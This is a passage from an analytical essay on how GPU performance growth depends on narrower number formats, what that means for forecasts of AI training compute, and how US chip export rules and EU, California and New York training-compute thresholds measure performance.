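Dally expects growth between these extremes. At his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, he said Nvidia could reach another ten-million-fold increase "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation".

That would already be a slowdown. The seven steps in his series brought twelve doublings, or 1.7 per step. Without narrower number formats, they would have brought 7.2, almost exactly one per step, so his target matches Nvidia's past gains from everything else. But those steps averaged 1.7 years, and Nvidia now introduces a new architecture about every two years. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, or fourfold by 2030.

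Fourfold growth is below the second scenario and above the third. Halving the format to two bits would give 3.6-fold when combined with gains from process technology and die area, so Nvidia could almost reach fourfold without any other new idea. Without a narrower format, it would need about 2.2-fold from sources other than process technology and die area. Rubin's record makes either route plausible. If Dally also counts the yearly updates as generations, his target becomes 16-fold, which is close to the old trend and much harder to believe after the B300 and the trouble with Rubin Ultra.

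Even so, doubling every generation would leave most of the ten-million-fold increase to the number of GPUs. Five doublings in ten years make each GPU 32 times as fast, and a ten-million-fold increase would then take

10,000,000 / 32 ≈ 310,000

times as many GPUs. The last increase of that size needed only 2,000 times as many. With a doubling every year it would still take about 10,000 times as many.

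Dally was more cautious in the slides for his 2024 talk. He expected better sparsity, number representation and data movement to make hardware another 10 times as efficient, but didn't say by when. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold in twelve years, or 1.81-fold a year, and at that pace a further tenfold gain would take less than four years. He also expected a gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient models, which would let developers do more with a given chip without raising its peak performance.

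### What Feynman could settle

If Feynman arrives in 2028, when the next halving of bit width would be due at the past average pace, its performance should help show which scenario is right. From Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS, the headline figure would rise to about 205 petaFLOPS in the first scenario, 115 to 145 in the second and 67 in the third.

A Feynman package with four dies and no other improvement would reach 100 petaFLOPS in FP4, not far short of the second scenario, just by doubling the silicon. Dense FP4 throughput per transistor is therefore a better test than the headline figure alone. The second scenario is the better guide if throughput per transistor rises well above Rubin's 104 trillion operations per second per billion transistors. If it stays near that level, Nvidia has run out of ways to make four-bit arithmetic denser, and the third scenario is the better guide.

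Confirming the first scenario requires a dense throughput figure in a format narrower than FP4 that is at least twice the chip's FP4 rate. The lack of such a figure would not entirely rule the scenario out, since a successor in 2030 could still halve the format's width. A delay would also matter, because a 2.3-fold gain is 52 percent a year if Feynman ships in 2028 but only 32 percent if it ships in 2029.

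## How do forecasts of AI computing power change?

Faster chips are only one reason developers can train larger models each year. Training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, is the product of four factors:

number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × run length

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a program actually reaches. If 100,000 H100s run in BF16 at 35 percent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do

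100,000 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Narrower formats raise only the second factor, so the effect of losing them depends on how fast the others grow.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. In its longer series, which starts in 2010 and includes other kinds of models, compute grew 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

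To separate the factors, Epoch AI took 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, excluding models fine-tuned from existing ones. In this group, using more chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth, or 48 percent if only the top five models count. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs. That leaves a little over a quarter for faster chips. The table applies these shares, on a logarithmic scale, to growth of fivefold a year.

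| Factor | Share of growth | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 40% | 1.9× | 25× |
| Run length | 33% | 1.7× | 15× |
| Speed per chip | 27% | 1.5× | 9× |

Utilisation is left out because Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models. Among those models, it rose about 10 percent a year, which would explain 7 percent of the growth.

Longer runs have thus contributed more than faster chips, and they may stop contributing soon. Epoch AI warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The reason is opportunity cost. A developer with a fixed release date who wants a longer run has to start it earlier, with slower chips, a smaller budget and older algorithms. In a simple model, these three together improve at a continuous rate g, and a run of L years is worth

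L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. If they improve tenfold a year, g is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the best run length is 1/2.3 years, or 5.2 months. Suppose narrower formats supplied a factor of 1.19 to 1.33 of that yearly improvement. Without them g falls to between 2.0 and 2.1, and the best length rises to between 5.6 and 6.0 months. Slower chips therefore make somewhat longer runs worthwhile, which recovers a small part of the loss.

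### Which operations does a forecast count?

Some forecasts need no correction because they never included the gains from narrower formats. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which they estimate to be 10 to 20 percent of the world total. They fitted trends to the systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing about 1.6-fold. Hardware cost and power both doubled every year. They measured performance in 16-bit operations, so their trend contains no gains from narrower formats to subtract.

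Their trend could still be too high for other reasons. The growth of 1.6-fold a year per chip agrees with the 62 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, but from the B200 to Rubin 16-bit performance rose 1.6-fold in two years, or only 1.26-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. If performance per chip grew 1.26-fold a year from 2025, the same system would need

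(1.6 / 1.26)⁵ ≈ 3.3

times as many chips, or about 6.6 million. That is pessimistic about useful performance, since Nvidia gave up some 16-bit throughput to make room for narrower formats.

Other forecasts use H100-equivalents, which divide a chip's performance by that of an H100. The result depends on which performance figure goes into the division:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit | Dense 8-bit | Dense, narrowest format on each chip |
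|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 18 |

A data centre with 100,000 Rubin GPUs has 400,000 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 1.8 million by the last. A reader who doesn't know which number format a forecast in H100-equivalents uses can't tell whether it includes the step to four bits.

Epoch AI's figures for the world's AI chips appear to measure computing power at eight bits. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. Its *Data Insights* give a similar rate for total capacity, 2.6-fold in the latest year, and describe the unit as 8-bit compute. These series include Rubin's large 8-bit gain but leave out the gain from FP4, so their growth rates would not change if formats stayed at four bits.

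Counting only 8-bit compute can also leave out progress that users notice. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, 1.8 times as much as 8-bit compute. FP4, faster memory and larger racks could all have contributed. If FP4 supplied much of the difference, growth in agent capacity will slow once users have moved to it, but the slowdown won't appear in the 8-bit figures.

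Dean (2025), in the *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses H100-equivalents. He expects the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Higher production accounts for a factor of 1.65 and better chips for a factor of 1.35. The factor for chips is far below the headline trend of about 2 and close to the 1.37 for 16-bit performance per dollar in the MIT group's data, so Dean seems to have included little or no gain from formats. Removing a factor of 1.33 for formats would leave almost no improvement in chips. If the two units are comparable, his forecast looks cautious so far, because Epoch AI measured faster growth, at 2.6-fold a year.

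Some of the growth in training compute comes from narrower number formats. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, regardless of bit width, so its total rises when a developer switches from BF16 to FP8 and gets more operations out of the same chips. The developers of the largest models mostly trained in 16 bits in 2020, and some now use eight. If that change doubled the number of operations over six years, it contributed a factor of 1.12 a year, and growth of fivefold a year would have been about 4.5-fold without it. Many developers have yet to adopt FP4 for training, so training compute could keep gaining from narrower formats for a few years after new chips stop introducing them.

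### Five years without narrower formats

For a forecast that does extrapolate headline performance, the correction follows from Dally's twelve-year breakdown. Narrower formats supplied a factor of 1.19 a year if they account for an eightfold gain, and 1.33 if they account for a 32-fold gain. After five years without them, performance per chip falls short of the old trend by

1.19⁵ ≈ 2.4 to 1.33⁵ ≈ 4.2

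The delay this causes depends on how fast everything else grows. If total computing power would have grown fivefold a year, it now grows 5 / 1.19 ≈ 4.2-fold in the milder case. It reaches the level forecast for the fifth year later by

ln 2.4 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.6 years

| Old growth per year | New growth per year | Delay in reaching the five-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.8–4.2× | 7–13 months |
| 2.5× | 1.9–2.1× | 14–27 months |

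The same loss costs twice as much time in the second row because there is less other growth to make up for it.

Epoch AI gives a reason to expect leading laboratories to move from the first row towards the second. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole because others still hold most AI chips. Within a few years the two companies may hold a much larger share, and their computing power can then grow only about as fast as chip production. At that point, slower improvement in chips would slow their growth more than it does now.

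Buyers could close the gap with more chips, but in the fifth year they would need 2.4 to 4.2 times as many as the old trend implied. Epoch AI puts current spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. If costs rise in proportion to the number of chips, closing the whole gap at today's scale would cost another $1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly 1 to 3 percent of world output. This would be in addition to the spending increases the old trend already assumed. Epoch AI writes that even speeding up production enough to continue the present trend would require "dramatic economic changes".

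Electricity demand would rise as well. Nvidia produces about 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, which is 864,000 GPUs a year. At 2,500 watts each, including supporting equipment, a year's output needs about 2.2 gigawatts of new capacity. With 2.4 to 4.2 times as many chips, it would need 5 to 9 gigawatts, so 3 to 7 more each year. The check on Dally's energy figures, which suggested that narrower formats improved performance per watt about 17-fold over the twelve years, gives a shortfall in the same range:

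17^(5/12) ≈ 3.3

Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, puts growth in demand for computation at fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. That implies GPUs improve about twofold a year, which matches Nvidia's headline trend and so includes gains from narrower formats. The number of chips or the time they run then has to grow twofold a year to meet demand. Without the format gains, GPUs would improve only 1.52- to 1.70-fold a year, and the number of chips or their running time would have to grow 2.4- to 2.6-fold.

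### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for his methods for running models in four bits, thinks the old trend was not a real trend. Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPU performance per cost "maxed out" around 2018 and that later gains came from features that each work only once: 16-bit precision, tensor cores, HBM, hardware that copies blocks of data in the background, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision.

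His argument rests on data movement, which smaller transistors improve less than they improve arithmetic. He writes that designers could easily put 10 exaFLOPS on a chip, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough. He expects formats below four bits to offer only trade-offs between memory use and arithmetic speed. He bases this on his own research into the best bit widths, which he says Blackwell's hardware reflects. He thinks improvements to racks and data centres will also run out in 2026 or 2027.

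Dettmers accepts that larger training runs still produce better models, but he holds that each equal improvement in quality requires multiplying the resources used. He argues that better GPUs used to offset much of that increase and that developers now have to cover all of it, so he gave scaling one or two more years before it becomes physically infeasible.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs reach only about 20 percent of peak performance, and inference often reaches less than 10 percent. Better software and FP4 training could recover much of the unused performance. Fu also calls models a lagging indicator, because developers trained the current ones on older chips, and no models had yet come out of clusters of more than 100,000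 of the latest GPUs. The two repeated these positions in a joint interview, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Dettmers's date for the peak doesn't hold up well. Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so half of the features on his list came before the supposed peak. In Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, FP32 operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs. The best value in the data was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card released at the end of 2022. This comparison excludes tensor cores and narrow formats.

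Dettmers's claim fits the newest chips better, at least in 16 bits, where Rubin hardly improves on the B200 in performance per dollar. In eight bits, however, performance per dollar rises 2.3-fold at trend prices. Part of that gain came from rearranging silicon, which arguably makes it another one-off, but designers have found a new one-off in almost every generation so far. Dettmers gives no strong reason why the four-bit step must be the last.

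The supply figures show no slowdown yet. Almost a year after his essay, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year and the computing power of new chips 2.5-fold. This doesn't refute his forecast, which runs to the end of 2027. He expected developers to keep going for a while by spending more, and they have.

Fu's headroom is real but smaller than 20 percent utilisation suggests. DeepSeek-V3, one of Together AI's two examples, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours (9.6 billion GPU-seconds). At six operations per active parameter and token, utilisation measured against the chip's FP8 peak was

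(6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹²) / (9.6 × 10⁹ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 17%

Utilisation was 35 percent when measured against the 16-bit peak, an ordinary result. It looks low against the FP8 peak partly because FP8 doubled the peak while delivered speed rose by less. Some of Fu's headroom is therefore the unused part of the gain from FP8, and a forecast that counts both the headroom and the full format gain would count that part twice.

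To make up for five years without narrower formats, utilisation would have to rise from 20 percent to between 48 and 84 percent. The lower figure is within the range of past training runs, but the higher one exceeds the 78 to 80 percent that Chen and Patel measured for Blackwell's tensor cores under realistic conditions. Their measurement also excludes time lost to memory or communication. At the historical rate of 1.1-fold a year reported by Epoch AI, utilisation would reach only 32 percent in five years. However, that rate comes from just 22 models, and a fixed format would give programmers more time to tune their software.

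The point about lagging models is sound, since FP8 and FP4 each took two years or more to reach a large training run. If formats stop shrinking, this lag delays the effect but doesn't reduce it. Dettmers and Fu are largely discussing different quantities. Dettmers means the peak performance that money can buy, and Fu means the share of that peak that developers use. Both could be right for several years, because delivered performance could keep rising even while chips improve slowly.

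### How much could better algorithms offset?

Developers can also reach the same results with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how long algorithms would take to make up the five-year shortfall at each of these rates.

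| Halving time | Gain per year | Time to make up 2.4× | Time to make up 4.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 6 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 10 months | 17 months |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 18 months | 29 months |

Most forecasts of AI progress already assume these gains, though, so algorithms would have to improve faster than before to offset the loss from formats that stop shrinking. Their rate of improvement would have to rise from the central estimate of 2.8-fold a year to between 3.3- and 3.7-fold. Both values lie inside the confidence interval, which is so wide that its two ends differ by a factor of about 200 after five years. A forecaster this uncertain about algorithms has less reason to worry about a factor of 2.4 to 4.2 from formats.

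The gains may also be smaller for developers with less computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of training compute. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take 2.2 to 3.5 years to make up the shortfall.

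If large gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress. Dettmers is even more pessimistic, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects little from further changes to it. Neither study can test that for current models, because the data in both end in 2023, before developers began using large amounts of compute to train models to reason.

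## What happens to performance and compute thresholds in law?

US export rules restrict chips above a certain performance, and laws in the EU, California and New York put duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of operations to train. The export rules multiply operations by bit width, while the training laws count every operation equally. If formats stop shrinking at four bits, chips will therefore outgrow the export limits about as fast as before, but the cost of a training run at the training laws' threshold will fall more slowly.

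### How the US rates a chip

The Commerce Department decides which AI chips need an export licence. The legal text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. Since makers count a multiply-add as two operations, TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit width. In the rule's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Only dense operations count. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest among them, and if the two operands differ in width, the bit width is that of the wider one.

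The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. (Dies from older processes with flat transistors don't count.) The rules combine the two measures:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

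The density test stops makers from escaping the limit by selling one powerful chip as several small ones. The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would stay in the stricter category.

### Why a narrower format leaves TPP unchanged

When a chip runs twice as fast at half the width, the two changes cancel out. The H100 and B200 follow this pattern:

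H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

The B300 does not, because its FP4 rate is about three times its FP8 rate:

B300: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, but 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

The higher number counts. These figures are for the versions in eight-GPU servers; the slightly faster versions in Nvidia's racks have TPPs of about 40,000 and 60,000. In general, if halving the width multiplies the speed by r, the TPP in the new format is r/2 times the TPP in the old one. For the B300, r is 3.1, so TPP rises by a factor of 1.56. If r is less than 2, the wider format still sets the rating, so a new format can't lower a chip's TPP.

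| Chip | Year | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 19 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 23 |
| B300 | 2025 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 35 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 88 |

The densities assume 800 square millimetres per die from the B200 onwards. A second die doubles TPP but does not change density, so the step from the H100 to the B200 is much smaller in the last column. Rubin's TPP uses its dense FP4 rate; the sparse rate would give 200,000.

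TPP rose 28-fold from the A100 to Rubin, or 74 percent a year. The switch from 8 to 4 bits did not directly add to this increase, but the shift of silicon from 16-bit arithmetic to narrower formats did contribute, as Rubin's row shows.

The end of narrowing could still affect TPP indirectly. Under the scaling law of Frantar and colleagues, two-bit arithmetic is worth using only if it runs at least 2.6 times as fast as four-bit arithmetic. A chip that reached this speed would have a TPP at least 2.6 / 2 = 1.3 times its four-bit rating, and that gain is lost if nobody builds one. Designers without a new format may instead add more FP4 units, as Nvidia did on the B300, which also raises TPP.

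Storing weights in two bits does not change a chip's rating if the chip multiplies them as FP4. A chip that multiplies ternary weights by 8-bit activations would rate as an 8-bit chip, no matter how simple its circuits are.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its restricted chips but had slower links. A year later the government replaced that test with the two categories (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). The A800 and H800 then needed licences too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 for export.

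Since January 2026 there has been a route for stronger chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the US to China and Macau, if the chip is below two limits:

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
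| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | Presumption of denial |

The chip must already have been on sale in the US when the rule came out. The total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP that US customers have received of that product. Exporters must show that they are not delaying US orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Exporters must also state the bandwidth of the chip's links to other chips, but the rule sets no limit on it.

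Few of these chips now seem to be entering mainland China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* cites a House committee's finding that the bureau had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then told investors on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government has restricted imports to promote domestic chips.

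Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a rule on rented computing power took effect. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often use one in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. If that is the sum of the individual ratings, it allows

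12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

12,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 85 Rubin GPUs

One Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs, at 10.1 million, stays below the threshold, but two together exceed it. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites if the sites work as one system. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion framework, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security had designed the framework to control large clusters of chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models worldwide. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and never did. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights has also been removed. Licence requirements now apply to particular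 destinations, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. The November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

### How large is the gap for importing countries?

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best Nvidia data-centre GPU with that of the best one that restricted countries could import. Their comparison ends with the B300:

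| Rules | Best exportable chip | Gap in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H800 | 3.54× |
| 2025 | H20 | 23.6× |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54× |

The 2022 and H200 gaps are equal because the H100, H800 and H200 have the same peak in narrow formats. Dividing 56,000 by the H20's gap of 23.6 gives a TPP of about 2,370, which is a density of 2.9 on a Hopper die of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia placed the chip just below the lower limits of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density.

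In TPP per dollar, the gap to the B300 shrank from 5.16 times with the H20 to 2.57 times with the H200.

Part of the 3.54 comes from the B300's unusual FP4 rate. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, the B300 is only 36,000 / 15,800 ≈ 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Rubin has since widened the gap to

140,000 / 15,800 ≈ 8.9

TPP also exaggerates the gap between the H20 and the B300 for running models. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth, which largely determines decode speed for a single user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 8 for the B300.

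The study assumes that the controls work and that no one outside US jurisdiction makes a comparable chip. The second assumption was already doubtful in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C does 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,500, so for a Chinese buyer who could get one, the gap to the B300 was 4.5 times instead of 23.6. Approving the H200 therefore only slightly changed the best performance per chip available. It mainly affected how many chips were available, because Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027, according to an estimate cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

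### How fast does a fixed limit fall behind?

In 2020 the A100 was just above the 4,800 threshold, and Rubin is now at 29 times that threshold. At 74 percent growth a year, the best chip takes about four years to go from meeting a threshold to reaching ten times that level.

The scenarios for 2030 can be restated in TPP, with two changes. Sparsity drops out because TPP counts only dense operations, and a halving of the width divides the gain in speed by two. With one more halving, the gain from Rubin is

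(4,800 / 2)^(1/3) / 2 ≈ 6.7

| Scenario | TPP gain, 2026–2030 | TPP per package in 2030 | Multiple of the 21,000 limit | Packages below 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more halving, other sources as before | 6.7× | 940,000 | 45 | 12 |
| No halving, other sources as before | 4.2–6.7× | 590,000–940,000 | 28–45 | 12–20 |
| No halving, instructions and sparsity spent | 1.8× | 250,000 | 12 | 47 |

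The first two rows agree if each past halving of bit width doubled performance, and the second is lower only if Dally's larger factor for formats is right. TPP depends much more on whether designers run out of other improvements. If a limit were set at the TPP of the best chip at the time, the best chip would take 15 years to reach ten times that limit in the last row, compared with about five years in the first.

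Regulators may not want limits to rise with the performance of the best chips. If the aim is to deny access to a certain amount of computing power, a fixed number works however fast chips improve. But as they improve, the 12 million threshold covers smaller and smaller installations. In the first row, 13 GPUs would already exceed it.

### Would foreign makers catch up sooner?

Chinese chips would catch up with a fixed limit regardless of what Nvidia does. Huawei needs a chip 1.7 times as fast as the 910C to pass the limit of 21,000. That would take about a year at Nvidia's past growth rate and three and a half years at the rate in the last row of the table. Once Chinese chips pass the limit, withholding weaker American chips would have little effect except to reduce the number of chips China has.

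Catching up with the frontier is harder. Rubin's TPP is 11 times the 910C's. Suppose that a follower improves by 74 percent a year, as Nvidia used to, while Nvidia slows to g times a year. The follower needs

ln 11.2 / (ln 1.74 − ln g) years

That is 12 years if g is 1.43, the low end of the second scenario, and 6 years if g is 1.16, as in the third. If the follower slows too, it may never catch up. The follower has an advantage because copying known designs is easier than inventing them. But Huawei depends on the same slowing process technology as Nvidia, and US controls restrict its access to manufacturing equipment. Huawei can also link more chips, as it does in CloudMatrix, which no per-chip limit affects.

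Del Sozzo and colleagues expect any gap from export controls to be short-lived. They cite Britain, which failed to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. They also point out that controls encourage workarounds, such as DeepSeek's methods for training on H800s despite their slower links. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, goes further and claims that Chinese-made chips have already cornered the Chinese market. But Beijing's import restrictions helped those chips, so their market position is weak evidence of how good they are.

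### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. None of the three laws distinguishes between bit widths, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one. The American laws also count integer operations. The EU's Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained in an integer format could argue that much of the work did not count toward the EU threshold.

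Suppose that a developer trains on 10,000 B200s at 40 percent utilisation. In BF16, each does 2.25 petaFLOPS at peak, and the run reaches 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 11.1 million seconds, or 129 days

In FP4, at 9 petaFLOPS, it takes 32 days. The table gives the same calculation for other chips.

| Format | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s | 10,000 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
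| BF16 | 292 days | 129 days | 72 days |
| FP8 | 146 days | 64 days | 17 days |
| FP4 | – | 32 days | 8 days |

Reaching the EU's threshold takes a tenth as long. The FP4 row understates the time needed, since delivered speed usually rises by less than peak speed. If FP4 ran 1.6 times as fast as BF16, as Nvidia reported for 8-billion-parameter models, the B200s would need 80 days.

The number format changes how long a training run takes but not how many operations a given model needs. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 83 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 200 billion × 83 trillion ≈ 10²⁶ operations in any format. A threshold meant to single out capable models can therefore reasonably ignore bit width, since a model trained in FP4 is only slightly worse than one trained in BF16. But narrower formats weaken a threshold meant to single out developers with large resources, because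 the same budget buys more operations.

An end to narrowing would slow that erosion. If 16-bit performance per dollar keeps growing 37 percent a year, as in the MIT group's data, and narrower formats add their past factor of 1.19 to 1.33, the price of 10²⁶ operations falls to a tenth after

ln 10 / ln (1.37 × 1.33) ≈ 3.8 years to ln 10 / ln (1.37 × 1.19) ≈ 4.7 years

with format gains, and after 7.3 years without them. Smaller developers would come under the American laws years later than the old trend implied.

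An end to gains from smaller number formats would make little difference to the largest developers. Their training compute grows about fivefold a year, so it rises tenfold in 17 months. Without format gains, the same rise would take 19 to 21 months. Grok 4's training compute was already five times the American threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute either from the model's size and data or from the hardware and running time. For the second method, developers also have to know which number format they used, so that they can use the right peak rate. A developer who trained in FP4 but multiplied GPU-hours by the BF16 rate would report a quarter of the true figure, unless the utilisation estimate was also based on the BF16 rate.

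### Adjusting training thresholds for precision

Lawmakers could multiply training operations by bit width, as the export rules do. The American threshold would become 16 × 10²⁶ bit-operations, and a developer with 10,000 B200s would reach it after 129 days in any format at the same utilisation. The threshold would then reflect how much hardware a developer uses, and a new format would not make it cheaper to reach.

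The drawback is that a four-bit operation is worth much more than a quarter of a 16-bit one. Frantar and colleagues found that a four-bit parameter is worth 0.747 of a 16-bit one. If the same holds for operations, a developer could do 4 × 10²⁶ operations in FP4 before reaching the adjusted threshold, equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶ in 16 bits. Switching formats would therefore let a model with about three times today's limit fall outside the law. Lawmakers could use 0.747 as the weight instead, but it depends on the training method and would need regular updates.

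Mixed formats would also make the count harder to check. If 85 percent of the operations use FP4 and the rest BF16, the average width is

0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 16 = 5.8 bits

so calling the whole run "four-bit" would understate the total by almost a third. An inspector would need to know the format of every layer.

The US has already abandoned one measure that took short numbers into account. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials concluded that the old formula, composite theoretical performance, had not kept up with computer architecture. It rated cheap off-the-shelf systems as highly as special-order vector computers. The replacement counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so it underrates AI chips. By that count, the B300 would appear 30 times slower than the older B200.

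### Limits on bandwidth, transistors and clusters

Bandwidth doesn't depend on the number format, and for running models it is often a better guide than TPP. But makers can design around bandwidth limits too. The 2022 rule applied only to chips above both of its limits, so makers could escape it by slowing a chip's links. The January 2026 rule closes that gap by requiring a chip to be below both limits to qualify for case-by-case review. However, its definition of memory bandwidth covers only DRAM, so a chip that keeps its weights in SRAM could count as having almost no memory bandwidth. Groq's chip does this, and its SRAM delivers 150 terabytes per second.

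The export rules also use transistor counts in one place. If a chip factory can't get a rating from an approved designer, it has to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence. Under the 2025 text, it could overcome this presumption by showing that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The factory can estimate the count from the die area and the density of its process, without knowing the chip's number formats. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the options for overcoming the presumption.

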